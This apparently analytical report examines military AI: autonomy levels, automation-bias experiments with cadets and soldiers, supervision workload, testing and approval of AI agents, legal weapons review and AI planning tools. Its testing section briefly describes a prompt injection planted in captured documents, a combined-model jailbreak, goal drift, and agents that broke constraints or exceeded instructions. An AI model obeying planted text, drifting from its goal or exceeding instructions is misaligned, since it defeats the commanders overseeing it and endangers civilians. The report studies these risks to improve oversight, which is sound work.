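| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Overconfidence in its output | Interpret and check the output | A map of probable tanks |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Fewer options, and bias from the start | Question the assumptions and the model's logic | An agent that drafts plans |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Passive watching | Fixed points for intervention and enforced reviews | An agent that reroutes convoys |
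| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within a defined mission | Responsibility spread over many people | Ethical limits and accountability built in beforehand | Munitions hunting tanks within set limits |
| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex surroundings | Nobody can say who caused an action, and fighting may escalate | Institutional control, validation before use, limits in doctrine | A drone force that picks its own missions |

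Annett and Giordano argue that autonomy is dangerous mainly when people's engagement weakens, so a level 3 system that an officer merely watches could be worse than a level 4 system inside well-designed limits. They offer reasoning for this but no measurements. The table is most useful at level 3, where it rules out the most common arrangement, a person watching a screen with no set time to act. With an enforced review, for example, the convoy agent could pause its route changes every two hours until a logistics officer has checked those it has already made.

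At levels 4 and 5, nearly all the required human engagement comes before the action, and an understaffed team could conclude that it can leave the screens unattended. But limits set beforehand would not be enough to protect the refugees on the coastal road. The munitions there search at level 4 and drop to level 3 when they request approval for a first strike, and jamming or a changed setting can move them between levels during the night. A supervisor therefore has to see the current level, which the unit that shot down the Hornet did not see.

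### Experiments on automation bias

All this assumes that a supervisor who sees a reason to doubt the machine will act on it. Critics expect the supervisor to approve the machine's output anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that automation bias and short decision times "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". Researchers have begun to test this claim on soldiers, and so far their results mostly don't support it.

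The work began with a 2022 survey experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adult civilians in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a human analyst or an algorithm then offered an identification, which was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could switch answers. The predicted chance of switching after an algorithm's advice was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those with a moderate background, and 16% among those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than very little knowledge does. Because switching to correct advice is sensible, these percentages measure the algorithm's influence rather than participants' errors.

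Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where careful participants could see when the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the algorithm in 3.9% of all trials with algorithmic advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. In just the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

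West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and the researchers think this may explain the gap, though the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right while the public got 52%. The public did little better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust the larger problem. That figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and an algorithm advised in four rounds out of nine, so there should be about 524 trials. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include nearly every trial, even those in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

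Labels imitating image-recognition software made no significant difference to other trainee officers' decisions to shoot, whether the labels were right or wrong. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report a 2024 experiment that put 81 trainees from the Australian Defence Force Academy at a simulated remote gun. Each watched 12 clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops, some with a weapon and some with a phone or camera, and decided whether to shoot. Only some of the clips carried labels. The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong. Participants could also see the stranger's hands for themselves, whereas an officer in a headquarters often has only the label. With 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

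The largest military test used a replica of a real targeting system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. He and his colleagues found no automation bias, but he cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

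These results count against the claim that soldiers naturally defer to machines. They are weaker evidence about how a supervisor would behave in the third month of a campaign, because the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time and participants had only minutes to get used to it. A headquarters would field a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. After a hundred correct identifications, an officer has good reason to check the next one less carefully, even though it may be wrong.

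The participants are another weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, finds that they often recruit lay people online and that a third of the studies it examined only simulated the AI. There is still little evidence from experienced officers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, but he measured what shapes their trust in AI, not whether they catch its mistakes.

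A headquarters can get better evidence of how well its staff catch errors by planting some in the recorded images they review, with no weapon connected. Airports test their X-ray screeners this way. If a duty officer catches only 12 of 20 planted errors, the commander knows that the review of each strike is weaker than assumed in the order.

### Explanations, confidence scores and delays

Explanations make people more willing to use a system. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between human and machine advice. This is an improvement only if the machine is right, because an officer who approves more of its proposals will also approve more of its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs prompt people to check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase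 misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. For example, a thermal image beside a photograph of a tractor lets an officer check whether the machine has mistaken a tractor for a tank, which the explanation "tank, because it resembles a tank" does not.

Confidence information changes behaviour even when it does not show how reliable the advice is. The West Point cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The researchers see this as good calibration, and in service it would be if the label were true, but in the experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either label. A manufacturer's "extensively tested" label could therefore make careful officers less careful in conditions for which nobody has tested the system. In a 2020 experiment with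 civilians, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that numerical confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make the joint decisions of person and model more accurate.

Some evidence, also from civilians, supports forced delays. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made some participants wait for the AI's advice, decide for themselves before seeing it, or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them least. In the aircraft experiments, everyone also gave an answer before seeing the advice, so the results may understate automation bias in a headquarters where staff see the recommendation first.

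For a strike planned over several hours, the staff could have an analyst record a judgement of the target before seeing the program's judgement. This takes a few minutes and leaves a record of how often the analyst and the program disagree. A pause alone is harder to justify. Thirty seconds helps only if the officer has something more to examine, such as a second image, and in missile defence the delay could let a missile sink the ship.

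### How many systems one person can supervise

Even a good display fails if one person has too many of them. The usual starting point is a formula that the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich published in 2003 for people controlling robots. Neglect time is how long a system can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. The number of systems one person can handle, the fan-out, is

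fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a patrol boat can run unattended for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of its supervisor's time. In that time the supervisor can attend to nine other boats, so the fan-out is 270 ÷ 30 + 1 = 10. Olsen and Goodrich reached the same figure from the share of the supervisor's attention that each boat needs. Each boat needs 30 seconds in every 300, or 10%, so ten boats take up all of the supervisor's attention.

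A person who is always busy has no time to deal with unexpected events, so Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to the interaction time in later work on drones. If each interaction involves 60 seconds of waiting, the fan-out falls to 270 ÷ (30 + 60) + 1 = 4. In their 2008 simulations, waiting cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from supervisors losing track of events and not noticing that a drone needed attention, which a better display can reduce.

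The corrected formula treats waiting as a fixed quantity, though it depends on how many systems there are. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes how robots that ask for help end up waiting for an operator who has become the bottleneck. A standard queueing model shows the size of the effect for the boats, if they ask at random moments and the supervisor needs 30 seconds on average:

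| Boats per supervisor | Share of time busy | Average wait before the supervisor responds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 11 seconds |
| 7 | 64% | 29 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 61 seconds |

Assigning ten boats to one supervisor is enough on its own to cause the extra minute of waiting. With four boats, most of that extra wait disappears, so a commander who can accept a half-minute wait might assign seven to each supervisor. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013), a mathematical model of a similar problem, gives operators a rest once they are busy more than 85% of the time and aims for 70%. Those thresholds are assumptions, but they lead to roughly the same number of boats per supervisor.

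Average workload can also hide dangerous moments. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load on one operator overseeing ten robots, using times measured with a single robot. In a test-tube task, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work, so ten would keep the operator busy 31% of the time. In a disk task, the figure for ten robots was 8.5%, and the fan-out formula would allow more than a hundred such robots. The paper notes that its averages do not limit the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times.

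In war, alerts tend to come together, because fog, jamming or an enemy attack affects every system at once. If an operator needs 30 seconds for each decision and ten boats send alerts in the same second, the last boat waits 270 seconds for the operator to turn to it. With four boats, the last waits 90 seconds. The loitering munition in the earlier example leaves its operator 21 seconds to call off an attack, so the same operator would be too slow to supervise even one. Adding operators would not fix this. Either the munition has to hold fire until it gets an answer, as the coastal road order requires when it requests a decision, or the display has to let the operator decide much faster.

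Bad conditions also shorten neglect time. If fog means that someone must check each boat after 60 seconds instead of 270, the basic formula, which ignores waiting time, gives three boats per supervisor instead of ten. Experiments suggest that one person can supervise only a few robots even in good conditions. *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that sent robots to explore underground under one supervisor. The team had designed for very little human involvement, but in its first field deployment the supervisor noticed that robots were reporting the wrong objects in the wrong places. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew. Newer software will need help less often, but its remaining mistakes won't necessarily be quicker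 to understand.

For the squadron of 40 boats defending the port, the basic formula gives four supervisors at a time. If each supervisor handles only four boats, the squadron needs ten at a time. Covering three eight-hour watches takes 30 people, or perhaps 36 with cover for illness and rest days. A commander who has only 12 people can run fewer boats at once, or let some patrol unarmed and supervise the armed ones properly. Someone also has to watch the supervisors' workload and take boats away from anyone who falls behind, which nobody can do while answering alerts.

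Commanders will be under pressure to cut staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) recount in *Beyond Targeting* that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the output is the same, each person now answers for a hundred times as much of it. Some of the other 1,980 people presumably moved data between systems, and their posts don't need to be restored. Others might have noticed mistakes, so before a headquarters cuts posts, it should list the checks those people make and decide who will take them over.

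## Testing systems and approving them for service

Supervisors can check only part of what a system does, so a headquarters relies on tests for the rest. Those tests are a good guide only if conditions in the campaign resemble the test conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists, among the risks of military AI, a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Staff can see that they have moved from forest to desert, but changes in an AI agent are harder to track because its behaviour can change while its surroundings and version number stay the same.

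### The assurance case

Engineers use an assurance case to set out their reasons for trusting a system. It has three parts. The claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers have observed. The argument explains why test observations support a claim about the system in the field.

For the agent that reroutes fuel convoys around damaged bridges, the claim might be that fewer than 1 in 100 of its route changes sends lorries over a bridge too weak to carry them. For evidence, testers run 300 simulated route changes and see no such mistake. If the runs are independent, an error rate of 1% would produce 300 clean runs only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. They then have to argue that the simulation resembles the campaign. If the simulator had a perfect list of bridges but the campaign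 has a survey from last month, another 300 simulated runs will not show how often the agent makes this mistake when it relies on the survey.

Richard and colleagues are most worried about cases that have claims and evidence but no sound argument, because these look complete. A contract can require 300 test runs, and the developer can deliver them without anyone asking whether the test conditions resemble the war. Richard and colleagues also distinguish testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. The decision to field the system usually belongs to someone outside the test team, who also weighs cost, schedule and military need. A commander may reasonably accept a poorly tested tool when the alternative is worse, but should know that they are making that choice.

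### What established tests take for granted

The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" when it launched Agent Network. To find out how much confidence such testing can justify, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO defence bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at which stage and against which criterion. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test on which the methods rely.

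| Testers assume that | An agent weakens this because |
|---|---|
| they can sort its possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | it combines tools and steps in ways nobody has listed |
| they know what inputs it will receive | it chooses its own sources during the task |
| its connections to tools and databases are fixed | the set can grow after approval |
| repeated runs are independent and come from one stable process | each step feeds the next, and memory can carry over between runs |
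| results stay valid until somebody declares a change | its memory alters its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| its objective stays fixed | it splits the goal into subgoals and reorders them |
| parts that work alone will work together | agents pass each other free text that no specification governs |
| a person can supervise it | it is opaque, it changes, and it may leave little time to intervene |

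Sorting behaviour into classes saves testers a great deal of work, but one class can contain actions with very different consequences. Suppose an agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. One shifts a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both count as unit reassignments, so a tester might sample only the maintenance move and learn nothing about the dangerous one. Sorting by consequence would be better, but nobody can list all the consequences in advance.

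A language model can treat text it reads as an instruction. If an agent built on one reads captured documents, an enemy can plant a document containing an instruction to ignore the northern sector, and no format check will catch it.

Agents that pass tests separately can still fail when combined. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt with two models that each complied with malicious requests less than 3% of the time. An attacker who used the two together got unsafe output 43% of the time. Because that attacker was trying to cause harm, the figure does not predict how often accidents would happen in a headquarters, but combined agents can also fail without an attacker. A supply agent may plan for a brigade to reach the river on day three while a strike agent plans for day two. Each plan is sound alone, and the fault appears only when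 a third agent merges them.

### When an unchanged system behaves differently

Three of the study's command scenarios show how a test result can stop applying although nobody has touched the software.

Two staffs can give a planning agent identical inputs and get different plans without either making a mistake. The agent works through many steps, so a small early difference, such as which depot it examines first, can lead to a different campaign. Two human staffs would also produce different plans, and variety can be useful. The danger is that a staff will run the agent once and treat the answer as the result of a calculation. If 18 of 30 runs recommend holding the port and 12 recommend withdrawing to the river, the staff should tell the commander about the 12, because the split means that either the choice is close or the planner is unstable.

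Variation between runs also makes upgrades hard to judge. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary differences between runs. A headquarters that replaced its planning system on such evidence might gain nothing.

In the scenario of the warships' shared map, the agent's memory, which carries over from watch to watch, does not distinguish what sensors observed from what the agent inferred. At eight in the evening, for instance, the agent might infer from a contact's course and speed that it is a fishing boat. At midnight the relieving officer sees a fishing boat on the map. At four the agent decides not to spend radar time on the contact because the map shows it as a fishing boat. The software is still the version that passed its tests, so the records give no one a reason to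 test it again.

Testers could get repeatable results by wiping the agent's memory before every run, but they would be testing it without the memory it builds up in service. Freezing the memory in service would defeat the purpose of having the agent. A better remedy is to label each item with its source when the agent stores it, so that an officer can later tell radar returns from guesses. Richard and colleagues think that few deployed systems do this.

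In the scenario about priorities, an agent that coordinates several levels of command reorders the priorities without being asked. For example, it might move surveillance drones from the port to a river crossing. It may have responded to a new report of enemy bridging equipment, which is the initiative its designers wanted. Or it may have misinterpreted "protect the port" as "stop the enemy crossing the river". The order to the drones is the same in both cases. Subordinate headquarters then retask their own units to match, which spreads any mistake.

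In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested language-model agents for goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal, by giving them a goal and then exposing them to competing ones. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that such models process, but every model drifted to some degree. Those models are now old, but Richard and colleagues also cite 2026 work in which many leading models broke constraints when testers pressured them to get results, and newer generations were not reliably safer. AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that some of their own agents had exceeded their instructions.

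Testers have no agreed measure that separates drift from sensible adaptation, but they can replay a recorded case and change one thing. If the agent still moves the drones after testers remove the report about bridging equipment, that report was probably not the reason for the move. Testers need to repeat the replay many times because runs vary, and they need a full recording of what the agent received, including its memory.

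### The narrower claims that tests can support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim, such as "this agent is reliable for campaign planning". They think more mature methods could support four narrower kinds of claim.

Testers can judge an agent acceptable for a stated role under stated conditions. The idea comes from driverless cars, whose makers declare the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle and then test it within those limits. War is harder to describe in advance than driving, and an enemy will try to push the agent outside the stated conditions. Even so, putting the limits in writing lets a staff notice when the campaign has exceeded them.

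Testers can also support claims about how an agent reaches its result. A convoy agent that tries to use a mined road fails a test of conduct even if it delivers the fuel on time. Reading thousands of records of agents' actions and reasoning is slow, so developers use another AI model as a judge, but these judges are easy to mislead. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. AI judges are therefore better at choosing which records people should read than at certifying a system.

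For a few critical actions, a separate program can check each one before it happens, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the rule behind the check is sound. This works for "use only cleared roads" but not for "keep the division supplied", which nobody can write as an exact rule.

The remaining claim is that variation between runs stays within a measured range on a stated set of tasks. Testers should report the worst runs as well as the average, because an agent can have a good average and still fail half the time in one situation.

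Richard and colleagues used public documents, so classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. They ran no new trials, and many of the remedies they discuss are recent proposals that nobody has validated in military command. They found the dozen specialists they interviewed through personal contacts. They did not assess whether people can supervise these systems, which would require experiments with operators and a stable record of the agent's behaviour against which to judge the operators. Their study gives good reason to question moving these systems from testing to field use, but it does not estimate how often agents fail in the field.

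### Legal review of new weapons

States also have to check whether the law allows them to use a system. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The words "some or all" in Article 36 allow a reviewer to approve a system with conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes fighters from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders those findings as a checklist, and a headquarters can write them into its orders as control measures.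 If no conditions would make the use lawful, the state may not field the vehicle.

A state that buys a weapon has to review it itself and cannot rely on the seller's opinion or another government's. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. The United States, which is not a party, conducts them as a matter of policy. Governments usually keep the results secret, so a coalition headquarters may use a tool without knowing which members have reviewed it or what conditions they set.

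It is disputed whether the duty to review covers decision-support software. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, consider it clear that the duty covers autonomous weapons but less clear that it covers decision-support systems. They report the ICRC's view that software built into a weapon platform counts as a means of warfare, and that software influencing how forces use weapons counts as a method of warfare. On that view, both would need review.

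Buchan reaches a similar result with a different argument. He defines a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Israel's Lavender and Gospel programs, which respectively mark people as suspected militants and propose buildings as targets, meet that definition even though people make the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not meet it.

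Trabucco and Larsen set out four tests that the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska proposes for decision-support software. The tests are whether the software could make the law harder to follow, is integral to military decisions, produces intelligence that commanders can act on, and contributes to causing harm. The convoy agent would probably fail the last test, and a program that ranks targets would meet all four. In a 2022 post on an ICRC blog, Klonowska also cites cyber tools as a precedent, since states have begun to review software that causes damage only through a chain of effects. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) likewise argues that a system's intended use and foreseeable effects are what matter under the law of war, so its lack of a physical form should not exempt it.

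Trabucco and Larsen think Klonowska overlooks procurement. Armed forces already test new software extensively before they buy it, and they could add a legal check designed for systems that are not weapons. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, which leaves out a separate program that ranks targets.

Better procurement would help, but procurement tests usually check whether software does what the buyer specified. A program could perfectly meet a specification to find every man who has telephoned a known militant, and a staff that treated its list as a list of lawful targets would still break the law. Someone has to examine the intended use, whether or not this is called an Article 36 review.

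It can also be difficult to decide when a changed system counts as "new" and needs another review. Buchan argues that a state must review a system again only after a material change, such as modifying defensive cyber software so that it can attack enemy networks. Australia's official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their service life. The Australian approach better suits an agent that accumulates memory, because the agent's behaviour can change materially without any single modification that would prompt a review.

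### An approval with an expiry date

Where tests cannot settle a question, Richard and colleagues would manage the remaining uncertainty by specifying when the evidence expires and making somebody responsible for it. A headquarters could do this with the following procedure, which uses the convoy agent as an example and illustrative numbers.

An approval first defines a limited mission. For example, it may allow an agent to reroute fuel convoys on cleared roads between the port and four depots, using three named data feeds. A separate program blocks any route that leaves those roads. The approval excludes any use it does not mention. This matters because staffs find new uses for a tool that works well, and within a month somebody may ask the agent which brigade should go short of fuel.

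Testers then measure how much the agent's answers vary. They might run 20 situations 30 times each, using an empty memory for half the runs of each situation and the memory the agent had built up by the end of a long exercise for the rest. If the agent behaves differently with a full memory, the empty-memory results are weak evidence of how it will behave in the later weeks of a campaign. The logistics staff should see the spread in arrival times, because deliveries that arrive before noon on average may still sometimes be late for a depot that needs fuel by noon.

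Once the agent enters service, the headquarters monitors it by keeping a frozen copy of the approved version. Each week it gives the copy 100 requests that the working agent has handled and compares their answers. Even identical copies will sometimes disagree, because runs vary. Suppose testing showed that identical copies choose the same route 90% of the time. Chance alone typically moves the weekly figure by about 3 percentage points, so a result of 88% could easily be chance, but a fall to 78% would indicate that the working agent has changed since it was tested.

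The system in service may have improved, since its memory now includes a month of experience with these roads. A logistics officer has to look at the routes on which it differs from the original copy and decide whether it has improved. The comparison should always be with the original copy, because a monitor that compared each week only with the week before could miss a slide of two points a week, which would take agreement from 90% to 78% in six weeks.

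The approval ends on a fixed date, or earlier after events such as a new model, a new data feed, another agent joining the system, or a move to different terrain. To avoid repeating every test after every small correction, the headquarters can agree in advance on a few changes that need only a short check. American regulators allow something similar for medical devices. Choosing the end date is harder because nobody yet knows how quickly evidence about agents becomes outdated. A cautious staff could start with 30 days and lengthen the period if the weekly comparisons stay steady.

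The approval names the agent's owner, who receives the weekly comparison, can suspend the agent and arranges the new tests before the date arrives. If the owner leaves without a named successor, the approval lapses. The document lists what the tests could not establish, and the answerable commander also signs it to accept that risk.

An approval can expire in the middle of a battle, when the staff has no time for tests and most needs the fuel to arrive. The commander should then be able to extend it for, say, three days and record the reason. But extensions can become routine, and after five of them the agent has run about two weeks past its original expiry date. Requiring a superior's agreement for the second extension would make this harder, and the superior would also learn that the headquarters has too few testers.

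## Planning a campaign with AI tools

Staffs plan a campaign in a fixed sequence of steps. They analyse the mission, develop several courses of action, play each one against the enemy's likely moves, compare the results, ask the commander to approve one, and write the order. Each step uses the output of the one before, so a mistake in the mission analysis can carry through to the final order, even if that order is well written. Developers now offer AI tools for every step, but most published trials cover short tactical problems.

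### Mission analysis

In mission analysis, the staff works out what its superiors want and what stands in the way. If a headquarters is ordered to hold a port until reinforcements land on day four, holding the port is a specified task because the order states it. Keeping two bridges outside the port intact is an implied task, because the reinforcements will need them to get to the front. The staff also lists constraints and studies the ground and the enemy.

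*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) matches a type of software to each of these jobs. A language model extracts the tasks from the superior's order. Fairly simple map software overlays rivers, roads and high ground. A generative model trained on enemy doctrine then uses the terrain and the enemy units that sensors have found to estimate where the rest are. If doctrine puts artillery on the far slopes of hills, for example, the model places the undetected guns there. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

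An officer needs to check the dashed lines most carefully, because they show where doctrine predicts the guns will be, and an enemy who has read the same doctrine can put them somewhere else. Someone also has to compare the list of tasks with the original order. A language model will reliably find "hold the port" in the order, but the order doesn't mention the bridges, and identifying a task that involves them requires understanding why the port matters.

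Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in which 14 students analysed a mission by the usual method in about five hours. Two other students did it with AI agents in two hours, including an hour spent setting up the agents. The work took about 70 person-hours by the usual method and 4 with the agents. The experimenters rated the agents' briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% if they excluded slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. The agents wrote clearer problem and mission statements than the 14 students did, but left out risk assessments because they had not been instructed to include them.

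The rating measures resemblance to the human briefing. If all 14 students had overlooked the bridges, the agents could have overlooked them too without lowering their rating. The trial also had only one team on each side. One feature of the design should be copied with care, because the agent that compiled the briefing received only the other agents' summaries, not the original order, and so could not detect what they had missed.

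A better-known claim is that planning teams using Thunderforge completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed the claim in October. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, runs Thunderforge as a planning programme. Scale AI leads the work, initially for the American commands in the Pacific and Europe, with Microsoft and the arms maker Anduril as partners, according to the company's *Thunderforge AI for American Defense*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the system would automate staff work, help draft plans and run wargames.

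The claim of a 36% time saving comes from an item promoting a Scale AI e-book. The item attributes the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization", so the only identifiable publisher of the figure is Scale AI, which sells the software. The saving is plausible, and would cut a five-hour analysis to a little over three hours. But without knowing who took part, what they planned and who judged the results, a headquarters cannot tell whether its own staff would save as much.

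### Developing courses of action

The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* sets five tests for a course of action. It must be feasible with the time, space and resources available, worth the likely losses, suitable for the purpose, distinguishable from the other options, and complete. Software can do much of the arithmetic for feasibility if it has current figures for fuel, distances and readiness. Only the commander can decide whether the losses are acceptable, such as whether holding a port is worth 500 casualties. Generated plans can easily be too similar, since a program can produce thirty that all defend the same river and differ only in where each battalion is placed.

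The US Air Force has published the most figures on this step. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams get a week or two to build a tool for one part of battle management, and military crews then try it in simulated combat. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, joined three of those parts. The table combines the official releases, all written by the Air Force's Deb Henley, with what officers told reporters.

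| Experiment | What the tools did | Time | Number of options | Share judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Found possible and permitted actions against an object | Crews with tools decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions | No share published; errors on par with humans |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds; humans took 16 minutes for 3 | 30 times as many as human-only teams | 70% in one case; accuracy on par with humans |
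| DASH 3, September 2025 | Built full courses of action | Under 1 minute; humans took about 19 | Not published | 97% for the best tool; 48% for humans |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | One captain's team did 5 or 6 tasks in the time of one | Not published | Not published |

The table does not show progress from one DASH to the next, because each tested a different function on different problems. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews in the first DASH worked without the tools and then with them on similar scenarios. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice.

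Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be unsound, and an officer who spent one minute on each option would need five hours to find them. The errors were not obvious. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that Major General Robert Claude mentioned tools that failed to choose the right sensor for the weather.

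DASH 3 produced the most striking result, with the best AI tool scoring 97% and human crews 48%. However, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) notes that the simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making the mistake Claude described. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets the best tool against human crews in general. Henley gives no score for crews working with the tools, which is how a headquarters would use them.

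Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, listed further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the crews problems outside their training and put them under time pressure. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, and the company with the best tool had converted all of it, including spreadsheets, into a form its software could process. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

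These conditions make the comparison unfair to the crews, but some also occur in war. A staff in a crisis faces unfamiliar problems and more documents than it can remember, and the best tools in the comparison retained everything. Those tools would be useful even if their advantage over a rested, experienced staff were much smaller.

MASH matters more for campaign planning because real plans pass through many steps. An orchestrator built by the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between different companies' tools. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) gives only one performance figure, which comes from Captain Adam Sochia's account and appears in the last row of the table. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous results (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

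Planners most need the missing figure, the share of plans that are workable, because errors accumulate when tools are used in sequence. If three tools are each right 97% of the time, and their errors are independent and uncorrected, all three are right 91% of the time (0.97³). At 90% each, this falls to 73%. The Air Force's model divides making an executable plan into 13 steps, and 13 tools at 97% would all be right only 67% of the time. People could catch some of the errors between steps, but the plan would then take longer than a minute.

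Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a Space Force member leading a mixed crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures for it, but Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems without a perfect answer. Such problems are closer to those of a campaign, but they are also harder to score because experts may disagree about whether a plan was workable.

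### Wargaming and comparing the plans

In a wargame, one group carries out its own side's plan, another plays the enemy, and the staff notes where the plan fails. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) argues that this is often the first step staffs drop in a crisis, because specialists need days or weeks to run the simulations. AI agents could operate existing simulators from plain-language requests, change the assumptions and run thousands of variations. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) describes similar work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where language models help write and review exercise scenarios.

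Wargaming is probably the best case for AI in campaign planning, since the alternative is often no wargame at all. But thousands of runs can share one wrong assumption. Park and colleagues explain that simulations at the operational level show units as symbols on a grid and give each a number for its combat power. Suppose a staff is testing the defense of a port. If the number for the attacking enemy division is too low because nobody knows about its new artillery, the port will hold in run after run. The staff should raise that number until the port falls, and then ask the intelligence officers how sure they are that the division's true combat power is below that level.

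Park and colleagues would test each plan against the enemy's most likely course of action. A careful staff also tests it against the most dangerous one, such as a landing behind the port. Park and colleagues' design allows the same model to generate both sides' plans, so a move that the model never generates will be missing from both. One easy safeguard is to have an officer play the enemy without the model, with orders to win.

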